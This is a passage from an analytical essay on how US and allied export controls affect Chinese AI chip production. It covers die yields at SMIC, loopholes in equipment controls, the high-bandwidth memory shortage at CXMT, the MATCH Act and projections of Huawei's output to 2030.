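Here exp(−x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power −x. Because area is in the exponent, a die with twice the area is much more than twice as hard to make.

Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each. SMIC does not publish its defect density, so this example assumes 0.3 defects per square centimetre. A × D is then 6.65 × 0.3, or about 2, and the yield would be 14%. The Ascend 950, which followed in 2026, has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each. At the same defect density, A × D is 1.2 and the yield would be 30%.

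| Defects per square centimetre | Yield of a 100 mm² die | Yield of a 400 mm² die | Yield of a 665 mm² die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 67% | 51% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 45% | 26% |
| 0.3 | 74% | 30% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 14% | 4% |

A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 80 of the larger dies or 143 of the smaller ones. At 0.3 defects per square centimetre, 11 of the larger dies would work, enough for five 910Cs, compared with 43 of the smaller ones, enough for twenty-one 950s. Each 950 contains 40% less silicon than a 910C, but a wafer of the smaller dies still yields more than twice as much working silicon.

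Epoch AI thinks yield is the likely reason for the change. Many of the 910C's dies reportedly came from TSMC, while the 950 depends much more on SMIC. The table shows that a smaller die helps more when defects are more common. At 0.1 defects per square centimeter, shrinking the die would raise the yield only from 51% to 67%, which might not justify a new design with less silicon in each chip. At 0.3, it would more than double the yield.

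The formula also helps reconcile seemingly contradictory reports about SMIC. When SemiAnalysis examined the Mate 60 Pro's processor, it credited SMIC with a good yield. A year later, the same firm's *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) reported rumours of poor yields, especially on large dies. A phone processor covers only about 100 square millimetres, so the same process could yield 74% on phone dies and 14% on the largest AI dies. Smaller mobile processors also made better business sense for SMIC, which therefore gave Ascend dies a fairly small share of its capacity, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025).

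Real yields are often higher than the formula suggests, because defects tend to cluster and designers can switch off a faulty part of a die and sell the rest. Both factors raise yields most for large dies. Even so, a small change in the number of defects greatly changes how many AI chips a fab can produce.

### Density, cost and capacity

SMIC's best mass-production process, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into each square millimetre, according to Epoch AI's figures for 2026. TSMC's N3P, which Nvidia uses for its new Rubin chips, fits 224 million. A designer using N+3 must therefore either accept about half as much circuitry in a die of the same size or make larger dies and lose a larger share of them to defects.

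Cost estimates are older and rougher. The American Enterprise Institute cites a March 2025 estimate that SMIC's 5 nm process, then in development, would cost 40–50% more than TSMC's equivalent, with yields as low as 20%. If the premium applies to each wafer, the gap per working die is much wider. For example, if TSMC gets 60 working dies from every 100 and SMIC gets 20, a wafer that costs 45% more makes each working die over four times as expensive. A commercial chipmaker couldn't survive with costs that high, but SMIC has state support, and Huawei can't order from TSMC. Patel and his co-authors wrote in 2024 that the subsidies needed were tiny compared with those China had given to steel, solar panels and electric cars.

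Patel and colleagues estimated in September 2025 that SMIC would have the capacity to process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They called the estimate conservative, and it leaves out fabs that Huawei is building for itself.

Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes about 1.07 million of Huawei's Ascend 950s of all kinds, which need 2.14 million dies. At 43 working dies a wafer, that takes about 50,000 wafers a year, or just over 4,000 a month, which is 7% of SMIC's estimated capacity for 2026. If defects were twice as common as in the illustration, the share would still be only about 23%. SMIC therefore seems able to make far more Ascend dies than Huawei can use, and a shortage of HBM limits Huawei's output this year.

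In 2024 and 2025, SMIC was still struggling to increase production, and Huawei would have made far fewer chips without TSMC's dies. A rule that kept a tool out of SMIC in 2023 could therefore have reduced China's output of AI chips in 2024, while losing the same tool today might not reduce output until the memory shortage eases.

### How many scanners China needs

The American Enterprise Institute estimated how many wafers China's imported scanners could process. ASML shipped 374 DUV machines worldwide in 2024, including 129 immersion models, which can make 7 nm chips by multi-patterning. Chinese buyers accounted for 70% of ASML's immersion sales, which suggests that they received about 90 of these machines. Most were from a series that prints at least 275 wafers an hour, so the institute puts each machine's maximum at 2.4 million passes a year, where a pass is one exposure of a whole wafer.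 It estimates that multi-patterning uses 1.5 to 2 times as many immersion-scanner hours per wafer as TSMC's EUV process. It concludes that the 90 machines could support several million 7 nm-class wafers a year, far more than Huawei needed.

Given its assumptions, the arithmetic is correct. Ninety machines making 2.4 million passes each would make 216 million passes in total. If only the dozen critical layers need immersion machines, each wafer takes 24–48 immersion passes, and the machines can process 4.5–9 million wafers. If every layer needed them, they could process about 2 million.

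Some of the assumptions are generous, however. To reach the ceiling of 2.4 million passes a year, a scanner would have to print 275 wafers an hour without ever stopping for maintenance, changing masks or reprinting a wafer. A more realistic 60% of that ceiling lowers the range to between 1.1 million and 5.4 million wafers. The 70% may also be a share of ASML's revenue, which would make the number of machines uncertain.

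The most important assumption is that all 90 machines work on advanced logic. Many actually went to fabs that make memory or older chips, which also need immersion lithography. A plant may also have plenty of scanners but too few of the other tools needed for the added steps. The calculation therefore gives an upper limit on what China's scanners allow, not a forecast of what Chinese fabs will make.

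A firmer estimate starts from SMIC's output, which is estimated at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, or 720,000 a year. At 24–116 immersion passes a wafer, and with scanners running at 60% of capacity, SMIC would need between 12 and 58 immersion scanners. China has several hundred, so the number of scanners would not limit SMIC even if the estimate were wrong by a factor of two or three. However, the controls have left China without any of the most advanced lithography machines.

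### What the denial of EUV did

The 2019 decision is unusually easy to assess. Only one company makes EUV machines, and China had none and could not stockpile them. The Dutch government blocked sales to all of China, so no unlisted buyer could order one on SMIC's behalf.

The equipment controls mainly limit transistor density. Epoch AI expects SMIC to stay at the equivalent of 5 nm or worse until at least the end of the decade, because a Chinese EUV machine is unlikely to be ready for production before 2030. SMIC's next process, N+4, should raise density by only about 20%, to 137 million transistors per square millimetre. TSMC, by contrast, plans to introduce a 1.6 nm-class process by 2028 and a 1.4 nm-class one in 2029.

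Huawei still plans to double performance with each of its next two generations of chips. Very little of that fourfold gain can come from SMIC's process, so Huawei must use larger dies or put more of them in each package. That uses more silicon per chip, and each packaging failure wastes more good dies. From 2030, Huawei also intends to stack layers of logic. Nvidia expects to do this two years earlier, with much denser layers, which would increase its density advantage from about twofold to nearly fourfold.

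TSMC made 7 nm chips in large quantities without EUV, so a fab can do this profitably if it has experience, the right tools and help from the toolmakers' engineers. The lack of EUV therefore cannot be the only cause of SMIC's poor yields at 7 nm, and the later rules may be another.

### What the rules from 2022 left open

The October 2022 rule was much broader than the EUV ban, but at first it applied only to the United States and only to fabs that made advanced chips. Both limits let Chinese buyers keep buying some equipment.

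Japan and the Netherlands followed the United States only in the second half of 2023, and the Dutch government extended its rules to further immersion machines and to measuring tools in September 2024. The American Enterprise Institute calls this delay a two-year window for stockpiling. American officials also tend to announce their plans well in advance. Patel and colleagues found that allied controls often came six months after the American ones or not at all, and that Chinese firms used the interval to rush in orders for years' worth of equipment. Many important Japanese suppliers got well over 40% of their revenue from China, and the rush orders earned them higher margins.

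When the allies acted, they matched the US list of restricted tools but not the US restrictions on particular buyers. A Dutch or Japanese company could still sell many tools to a fab that an American company could not supply. Neither country had matching rules on re-exports, so a tool could also reach China through a third country.

American companies got around US export controls by manufacturing abroad. In October 2024, *Fab Whack-A-Mole* gave the example of an etching chamber needed for the most advanced transistors. The American toolmaker Lam Research could not ship it to China from the United States, but could legally supply it to an advanced Chinese fab from a factory in Malaysia, as long as no US persons took part. That December, the US widened its foreign direct product rule, which made such arrangements less useful, but it continued to exempt Japanese and Dutch companies.

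Controls on named buyers were even easier to avoid. SMIC has two fabs joined by an overhead track that carries wafers automatically between them, which Patel and colleagues call a wafer bridge. One fab was on the Entity List and made advanced chips, while the other officially made only older chips and could import most tools freely. Similarly, in Shenzhen, the unlisted start-up Pengjin High-Tech was building a cleanroom across the street from PXW, a listed maker of advanced logic chips.

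Both Shenzhen companies belong to a network of fabs, toolmakers and materials suppliers that Huawei controls, with heavy support from the Chinese state. According to the same article, the network bought almost no foreign equipment in 2022 but was on course to buy $7.3 billion worth in 2024, which made it the world's fourth-largest customer. More than half of the equipment came from American companies. Together with SMIC and the memory-maker CXMT, the network would have ranked second, behind TSMC.

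Satellite images and company records show which companies could have shared tools, but not how many tools moved. A fab next door to SMIC may really make older chips. Even so, the arrangement makes an end-use rule hard to enforce, because a customer can change what a machine makes after inspectors leave.

Servicing remained a gap in the controls. Despite the rule on US persons, ASML often does its own maintenance on site in China, where its immersion machines need specialist attention about every six months. Fujian Jinhua closed in 2019 partly because foreign engineers left, but SMIC never lost all of its toolmakers at once as Jinhua had. Chinese fabs have also upgraded older ASML machines to make better chips than the machines were sold to make. The Bureau's December 2024 rule restricted software that enables such upgrades, but Chinese engineers have reportedly continued them with their own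 tools.

### Whether the later rules added much

Foreign toolmakers' sales are the simplest evidence that the controls added little. ASML, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA sold $38 billion of equipment to China in 2024, according to a 2025 investigation by the US House select committee on China. ASML alone sold nearly $12 billion of that, more than a third of its revenue. American toolmakers' sales stayed near their all-time high through a downturn in the chip industry, mainly because of Chinese demand. Applied Materials' chief executive, Gary Dickerson, estimated in 2024 that trade rules had shut the company out of a little over 10% of the Chinese market. If that share is typical of foreign toolmakers, the rules left almost 90% of the market open to them.

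SMIC was selling 7 nm chips before the October 2022 rule, so that rule cannot have determined whether it would reach 7 nm. The lack of EUV had already limited how densely SMIC could pack transistors, and later rules could not lower that limit. They could affect how many wafers SMIC processed and how many of the dies worked. By 2026 SMIC had several times the capacity that Huawei needed for AI chips.

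Total sales, however, are a poor measure of how the controls affected advanced fabs. Most of the tools that China buys are for making older chips and memory, which the rules deliberately left mostly unrestricted. The tenth of the market that Applied Materials lost was the part that mattered most for AI. Total sales can also hide the loss of a major customer. Lam Research's largest customer, a Chinese maker of flash memory, fell under the restrictions in 2022 and, as Lam's finance chief put it, "went away in '23". Lam made up the revenue from other buyers within about a year, but the customer could not replace Lam as easily.

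Heavy buying can also mean that firms expect controls to hurt them. A fab that buys years' worth of equipment in advance ties up money, has to guess what it will need and can't stockpile help from the supplier's engineers. China's share of ASML's revenue fell from over a third in 2024 to about a fifth, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). This fall would fit the explanation that firms bought early, but stricter Dutch licensing or faster growth elsewhere could also have caused it.

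Defenders argue that the later rules cut fabs off from spare parts, expertise and the best tools for each step. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* harshly criticizes the loopholes but concludes that the controls slowed China. It estimates that SMIC was about five years behind TSMC in 2024. A 2025 article by the same authors lists export controls, the immaturity of the process and the size of Ascend dies among the reasons for SMIC's poor yields.

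If better inspection tools and resident American engineers had reduced SMIC's defects from 0.3 to 0.2 per square centimetre, the yield of an Ascend 950 die would have risen from 30% to 45%, according to the yield formula. SMIC would otherwise have needed 50% more wafers to make as many working dies. The yield of the larger 910C die would have nearly doubled. These figures are illustrative, because nobody outside SMIC knows how many of its defects come from the controls and how many from inexperience.

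The later rules therefore plausibly slowed SMIC somewhat, and may have reduced its yield, but the case that they sharply reduced China's supply of AI chips is weak. In 2024 and 2025, TSMC's dies made up for much of what SMIC could not produce. In 2026, the memory shortage meant that more logic dies would have gone unused.

The effect of the equipment controls could grow. Once memory is more plentiful, low yields of logic dies will again reduce the number of chips China can make, and its stockpiled tools will wear out. The controls would then matter more than they did when Washington introduced them, if the gaps in coverage have closed and China has not learned to make the restricted tools.

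### Chris Miller's SMIC with EUV

In AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, argues that SMIC would probably have become the second-largest maker of advanced AI chips if the Dutch government had allowed the 2019 sale of an EUV machine. It would have been behind TSMC but far ahead of Samsung and Intel. In his scenario, SMIC would have received its first EUV machine in 2019 and probably bought many more, and the Chinese government would have increased its investment to match. Western companies, expecting SMIC to drive down prices, would have invested less in their own factories. Miller points out that this has already happened with less advanced chips, for which China could buy tools freely.

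If he is right, the equipment controls have had an enormous effect, mostly from their earliest and simplest part. But the argument depends on several assumptions.

Without the controls, SMIC would still have needed ASML to supply the EUV machines. ASML sold only 48 in 2025, after years of expansion, and TSMC, Samsung and Intel all wanted them, so each machine sold to SMIC would have made another buyer wait longer. The Chinese government could have paid to secure some machines for SMIC, though perhaps not the dozens that a very large producer needs.

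SMIC would also have had to learn to use EUV machines. Samsung has had them for years and has still struggled with yields on its advanced processes, while Intel fell years behind TSMC. SMIC's success with multi-patterning suggests that its engineers are very good, but EUV alone has not made any company a rival to TSMC.

Miller compares the actual world with one that has no controls on chipmaking tools, so his result reflects all those controls together and can't be attributed to the 2019 decision on the EUV sale alone. If Washington had allowed that sale but still put SMIC on the Entity List in 2020 and restricted tools in 2022, SMIC might have owned EUV machines that it could not fully use because it lacked the American tools needed alongside them.

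SMIC would also have needed customers. Huawei turned to SMIC because Washington had cut it off from TSMC in 2020. Without any chip controls, Huawei would probably have stayed with TSMC, and other Chinese firms would have bought from Nvidia. SMIC's rise to second place is much more likely if only the equipment controls are removed, because the chip controls would have left a very large group of Chinese buyers with no other supplier.

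Coming second is also easier than it sounds, because TSMC makes the leading AI chips for Nvidia and most of Nvidia's competitors. A distant second place might have greatly changed China's supply of computing power without threatening TSMC.

To show that China remained a marginal producer, Miller cited the US commerce secretary's statement, now outdated, that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025. Patel and colleagues considered that figure far too low, and Epoch AI puts the total at 800,000. Many of those chips contained TSMC dies, so the higher number does not overturn Miller's description of SMIC. However, the gap between the actual SMIC and the one he imagined is narrowing.

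CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* discusses China's rise in solar panels and electric cars, and cautions against using a few anecdotes to decide when export controls work or what would have happened without them. That caution applies both to Miller's comparison with older chips and to the claim that the Mate 60 Pro proves the controls failed. The least speculative part of Miller's account is that SMIC could have made denser chips with EUV. It is much less certain how many more chips it would have made.

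### The MATCH Act

Congress is close to voting on the MATCH Act, which would address most of the gaps in the later rules. Senators Pete Ricketts and Andy Kim introduced the bill in April 2026. It would ban the sale and servicing of immersion machines and other critical tools in China.

In July, congressional leaders moved to add the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill together with two measures on chips, and Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott of the Senate Banking Committee, the last committee chairman who had to approve the plan, did so on 3 December (Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Senator Ruben Gallego then suggested that the act was too broad and might have to wait until 2027.

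The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published the negotiated text of the defense bill on 8 December. It includes the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). The House could vote on it within days, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). As of 9 December, neither chamber had passed the negotiated bill.

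The US defense authorization bill exempts existing plants in China that belong to foreign companies from its new equipment controls, according to the South Korean newspaper Busan Ilbo's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026). The exemption protects companies such as Samsung and SK Hynix, two of the world's main memory-makers, but does not help SMIC.

The Dutch government is still trying to stop the bill. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, left for Washington on 9 December, and the prime minister, Rob Jetten, has called the bill "extremely ill-advised" (ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026)). The investment research firm Morningstar estimates the bill threatens €5–7 billion of ASML's sales in China, but thinks ASML could sell most of those machines elsewhere.

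A countrywide ban on sales would make it pointless to set up an unlisted company next door to a listed one. But it would do little to reduce SMIC's current output, because China already has several times as many immersion scanners as SMIC's advanced lines need. The ban on servicing could have a larger effect. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* estimated that if Washington cut off both sales and service for all equipment with any American content, existing Chinese fabs would be severely handicapped within six months, and perhaps unable to operate.

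That may be too pessimistic about China's ability to adapt. Chinese engineers have hundreds of scanners and could take parts from machines on older lines to keep the few dozen that make AI chips running. But they have little experience with the repairs that ASML has always done for them. SMIC's lost output would depend on how quickly they learned to do those repairs, and on whether the Dutch government agreed to make ASML's engineers stop servicing the machines.

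## Why memory now limits Chinese AI chip output

AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as well as logic dies, and China is short of HBM, so SMIC can make more logic dies than Huawei can use in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce about 1.5 million Ascend chips that year, but that only about 240,000 of them will use Chinese-made HBM. The rest will use stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM, or a slower Chinese substitute.

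### What HBM does for an AI chip

A processor that calculates faster than its memory can supply data spends much of its time idle. Manufacturers make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking eight or more dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, and joining them with vertical copper wires called through-silicon vias. The stack sits on a piece of silicon with thousands of connections to the logic die. Memory elsewhere on a circuit board has far fewer connections and delivers data much more slowly. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* cites an estimate that HBM accounts for about half the cost of manufacturing an Nvidia AI chip.

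A language model needs fast memory more for writing an answer than for reading a prompt. During prefill, when the model reads the prompt, the chip processes many words at once, so it uses each weight many times after fetching it. During decode, when the model writes the answer, the chip must read the weights again for each new token (a word or part of one). If the weights take up 100 gigabytes, a chip whose memory delivers 4 terabytes a second can read them 40 times a second. A chip with 1.6 terabytes a second can read them only 16 times, however fast its arithmetic. Each pass can produce tokens for many users, but each user's answer still appears at less than half the speed on the chip with slower memory.

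### The smaller of two numbers

Suppose a country has L usable logic dies and each AI chip needs a of them. It also has M usable HBM stacks and each chip needs b. The number of chips it can finish is:

N = min(L / a, M / b)

Here "min" means the smaller of the two. Huawei's Ascend 910C has two logic dies and eight 16-gigabyte HBM stacks. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, would produce about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026. The example below uses that figure and an assumed supply of 2 million logic dies.

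| Case | Chips the dies allow | Chips the stacks allow | Finished chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million dies, 2 million stacks | 1,000,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| Twice as many dies | 2,000,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| Twice as many stacks | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |

New tools that doubled the supply of logic dies would add no finished chips and would leave 3.5 million dies unused, while doubling the supply of memory would double output. Memory would remain the limit until supply reached 8 million stacks. Some chips also fail in packaging, but this reduces the number of chips that the logic supply and the memory supply each allow by the same proportion, so memory is still the limit.

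Patel and colleagues forecast that Huawei could make about 300,000 910Cs in 2026 using only Chinese HBM, but more than 5 million if it had enough HBM for all the logic dies China could make. The second figure is best read as an upper limit, because it would require 40 million HBM stacks, about three times as many as China had ever stockpiled, in a year when memory is scarce everywhere. Even Nvidia, the largest buyer of HBM, is reducing the memory in next year's flagship chip. Without US controls, Huawei would still have had to outbid Nvidia and others for much of that supply.

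China's requests in trade talks also suggest that memory is the main constraint. According to Patel and colleagues, Chinese officials asked the US to relax its restrictions on HBM, but did not ask for lithography tools or more access to TSMC. This is only indirect evidence, because negotiators may ask for what they think they can get.

### The December 2024 control and the stockpile

Until December 2024, Chinese firms could freely buy most HBM on its own. The Bureau of Industry and Security then began requiring a licence, which it refuses by default, for any stack with a memory bandwidth density (bandwidth divided by area) above 3.3 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. CSIS reports that this blocks HBM2E and everything newer. Chinese firms may still buy HBM2, which dates from 2016, but only directly from approved sellers and not for AI chips.

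The control reaches Samsung and SK Hynix through the foreign direct product rule and, like the chip controls, covers Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

The Bureau announced the control on 2 December and required full compliance by 31 December. By Patel and colleagues' count, Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates, out of a total stockpile of about 13 million. If a fifth of chips fail in packaging, that shipment was enough for 700,000 Ascend 910Cs, almost as many chips as Huawei made in all of 2025. In its first year, the control therefore had little effect on Huawei's output.

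Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80% of the stockpile, or 10.4 million stacks. It estimates that Huawei used about 7.6 million of them to make 300,000 of its older 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Memory smuggled in 2025 left enough of the stockpile for another 150,000 chips in 2026. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stockpile this year.

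Epoch AI's smuggling estimate is highly speculative. It is based on unusual revenue jumps at two Samsung memory distributors that analysts suspect of supplying China, and it assumes a price of $15 a gigabyte. Chinese chipmakers now pay several times the normal price for HBM through unofficial channels, according to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). Huawei and three smaller Chinese designers have raised their AI chip prices by 20–50% as memory costs have risen.

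### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's production from the memory available for each kind of chip. The last column converts those estimates to H100e, counting each Ascend 950 as about 0.5 and each 910C as about 0.8.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign stockpile, stretched by smuggling in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
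| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Chips with foreign HBM make up a third of the units but more than two-fifths of the computing power, because the 910C has a faster processor than its successor. Chips with Chinese HBM provide only about a seventh of the computing power. When the stockpile of foreign HBM runs out, Huawei will therefore have to replace a large part of its output just to keep the total from falling.

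Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 5.9 million chips in 2026, with computing power equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's total is just under 4% of that computing power, and at most 6% if every uncertain estimate turns out in Huawei's favour.

The IAPS estimate of 1–2% seems to contradict this because the two sources compare different things. Epoch AI compares Huawei with Nvidia alone and counts every Ascend chip, whatever memory it contains. IAPS compares China's domestic production with that of all American companies, including Google and AMD.

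As a rough calculation, if Nvidia accounts for 60% of American output, which is about its share of the world's stock, American companies will produce about 38 million H100e this year. Huawei will produce about 500,000, not counting chips with foreign HBM. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of Chinese production at about 80%, so China would produce about 625,000 H100e, or 1.6% of the American total. Counting the chips with foreign HBM would raise this to 2.9%. IAPS does not explain its method, but its range is consistent with counting only the chips that China can make without foreign memory.

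### What Huawei gives up with the 950PR

Both versions of the Ascend 950 have the same logic dies. The 950DT has up to 144 gigabytes of HBM that delivers 4 terabytes a second. The 950PR has 128 gigabytes of memory but delivers only 1.6 terabytes a second, half as much as the older 910C. Epoch AI infers from photographs and the chip's specifications that the 950PR uses something close to LPDDR, the low-power memory in phones and laptops. At the start of 2026, CXMT was already making LPDDR in large quantities but had very little HBM to offer.

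The 950PR loses little speed in prefill, when the model reads the prompt, because arithmetic is usually the limit there. It is much slower in decode, when the model writes the answer. Huawei can therefore use 950PRs for prefill and save the scarce 950DTs for decode. This is a sensible design, and Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 has nearly the same speed and bandwidth as the 950PR. But operators still need enough chips with fast memory for decode.

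Patel and colleagues are more pessimistic and consider slower memory unsuitable for leading models. Developers now train these models partly by having them write huge numbers of trial answers and rewarding the good ones, and writing those answers is decode work. The 750,000 950PRs' H100e therefore overstates how much they add to China's ability to train and run the best models. Huawei's published plans through 2029 show no further chips like the 950PR.

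Huawei has also reduced the amount of HBM in each chip. The 950DTs shipping this year probably have 96 gigabytes, in four stacks, instead of 144. Huawei can therefore make more chips from the same supply of HBM, but each chip can hold less of a model, so the operator must spread the model over more chips.

### CXMT's expansion

CXMT is the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker, with a tenth of global DRAM revenue. It used about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. In the SemiAnalysis forecasts that Epoch AI uses, this rises to 30,000 by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Output of finished chips lags well behind this capacity, because a wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished chip and most of each year's new capacity arrives late in the year. Accounting for these delays lowers Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 chip output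 using Chinese HBM by three quarters.

CXMT's memory is also behind in quality. Samsung is already selling HBM4, the generation after HBM3E. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported in August that CXMT was making small quantities of HBM3E, which earns most of the industry's HBM revenue. By late October, CXMT had sent samples to Chinese chip designers and planned limited production by the end of the year. Reuters' sources put its yield at 20–30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, and one said its HBM3E performed more like the previous generation.

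Stacking makes high yields hard to reach. If each layer and its connections work with probability y, and one bad layer ruins the stack, the yield of a stack with n layers is:

Y = yⁿ

For an eight-layer stack, a 25% yield means that each layer works 84% of the time, and a 70% yield means 96%. That moderate improvement per layer would nearly triple the number of working stacks from the same wafers. If each layer still worked 84% of the time, moving to twelve layers would cut the yield from 25% to about 12%.

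### How tightly the controls bind CXMT

CXMT is not on the Entity List. The Trump administration held off adding it, along with the AI developer DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies (Shepardson, *Trump’s Commerce chief Lutnick criticized over chip exports after Nvidia CEO resignation*, 2026). Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, urged the Commerce Department in November to cut off CXMT's access to American technology. The Pentagon has listed CXMT as a Chinese military company since January 2025, and CXMT is suing to be removed (Evertiq, *CXMT sues Pentagon over ‘Chinese military company’ designation*, 2026). The Pentagon listing does not in itself restrict exports.

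Other rules do apply to CXMT. The October 2022 end-use rule covers fabs that make advanced memory as well as advanced logic. The December 2024 rule added tools for making DRAM and advanced through-silicon vias, wherever in China the buyer is. It also covers South Korean toolmakers, because South Korea has no equivalent controls.

These rules leave several gaps. CXMT expected to be added to the Entity List in 2024 and bought years' worth of tools in advance, according to Patel and colleagues. An advanced South Korean machine for bonding HBM layers needs a licence, but CXMT can use older, slower machines at little extra cost. Tokyo Electron can freely sell China tools for etching through-silicon vias, although Lam Research can't. Epoch AI finds no controls on most of the machines that align, bond and cut stacked dies. CXMT can also send wafers to Chinese packaging companies for stacking, so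 a rule that named only CXMT wouldn't cover that step.

Adding CXMT to the Entity List would make it harder for the company to buy American tools for an older DRAM line and then use them for HBM. It would have less effect on purchases of Japanese tools unless Japan adopted a matching restriction.

### Projections to 2030

Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese HBM, Huawei would produce the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. Across Epoch's whole uncertainty range, Nvidia would produce more than 20 times as much as Huawei. Even if Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese makers supplied to it, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would produce the equivalent of about 11 million H100s, or 11% of Nvidia's output.

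In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, Chinese companies process 2 million DRAM wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM. Huawei would then produce 12–18 million H100e, or 12–18% of what Nvidia is likely to produce in 2028. Other analysts expect at most about 1.4 million DRAM wafers a month. The scenario also relies on the Ascend 980, a chip for which Huawei has published no specifications. Epoch AI assumes it will have eight times the arithmetic speed of this year's 950DT but only four times the memory, so each gigabyte of HBM would support twice as much computing.

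Epoch AI also expresses the gap between Nvidia's output and what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM as the product of two factors.

| Year | Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 73 times | 2.7 times | Nearly 200 times |
| 2028 | 11 times | 9 times | About 100 times |

The memory shortage accounts for about four-fifths of Huawei's disadvantage in 2026 and half in 2028, measured on a logarithmic scale because the factors multiply. The memory factor reflects the HBM control, the restrictions on CXMT's tools and CXMT's inexperience. The other factor depends heavily on transistor density, so the lack of EUV should explain much more of Huawei's disadvantage by 2028 than it does now.

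The 2028 split depends partly on how much memory Nvidia puts in each chip. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia's Rubin Ultra will have 256 gigabytes, although early reports put it at 1 terabyte. With 1 terabyte, each gigabyte would support only a quarter as much computing, and Nvidia could make far fewer of the chips from the same supply of HBM. Some of Nvidia's projected lead therefore comes from the assumption that it will use less memory per chip.

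### What the shortage means for the equipment controls

While memory is the limit, equipment controls can reduce China's output of HBM-equipped chips much more through CXMT, which makes memory, than through SMIC, which makes logic chips. Denying SMIC another etching tool would reduce that output little or not at all. The size of the effect through CXMT is uncertain because nobody outside the company knows how much of its low yield comes from missing tools. CXMT would probably trail SK Hynix even with the same machines, because SK Hynix has made HBM for more than a decade.

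The MATCH Act would ban servicing of immersion machines at both CXMT and SMIC. Any production lost at CXMT would reduce China's supply of HBM-equipped chips, whereas SMIC could lose some production without affecting that supply.

J.P. Morgan's analysts doubt that logic dies are so plentiful. In 2025 they forecast that Huawei would get only 800,000–850,000 large logic dies (counted as 700 mm² dies) from Chinese fabs in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*. Epoch AI's 1.07 million Ascend 950s need about 1.2 million dies of that size. If J.P. Morgan is right, logic limits the total number of Ascends, and better tools at SMIC would allow Huawei to make more 950PRs, which need no HBM. Memory would still limit the number of 950DTs, because all 320,000 of them need fewer than 400,000 of the forecast dies. However, a more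 recent report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends this year supports Epoch AI's higher figure.

Logic production is likely to become the limit again if Chinese memory production grows as fast as in the 2030 scenario. Suppose SMIC's next process fits 20% more computing into the same area and yields stay at the illustrative 43 working 950-sized dies per wafer. Producing 12–18 million H100e would take about 77,000–115,000 wafers a month, while SMIC may have capacity for 80,000 a month across all its advanced chips in 2027. Better designs and Huawei's own fabs would help, but China would again need many more tools for making logic dies.

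## What China planned to make for itself before the controls

To make more logic dies and memory, China can either buy the tools abroad, while foreign governments still allow it, or build its own. The Chinese government has wanted to build them domestically since at least 2006, twelve years before the United States began the current era of chip restrictions by cutting off the telecoms company ZTE. Defenders of the equipment controls cite this history to argue that the controls did not cause China's drive to build its own tools. Critics sometimes cite it to argue that the controls achieved little, because China was going to replace foreign tools anyway.

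The history supports defenders of the controls much better than their critics, because China planned to make both advanced chips and chipmaking tools domestically. A fab in China can make advanced chips with foreign tools. Equipment controls obstruct the chipmaking goal and may speed up the toolmaking goal.

### The plans of 2006, 2014 and 2015

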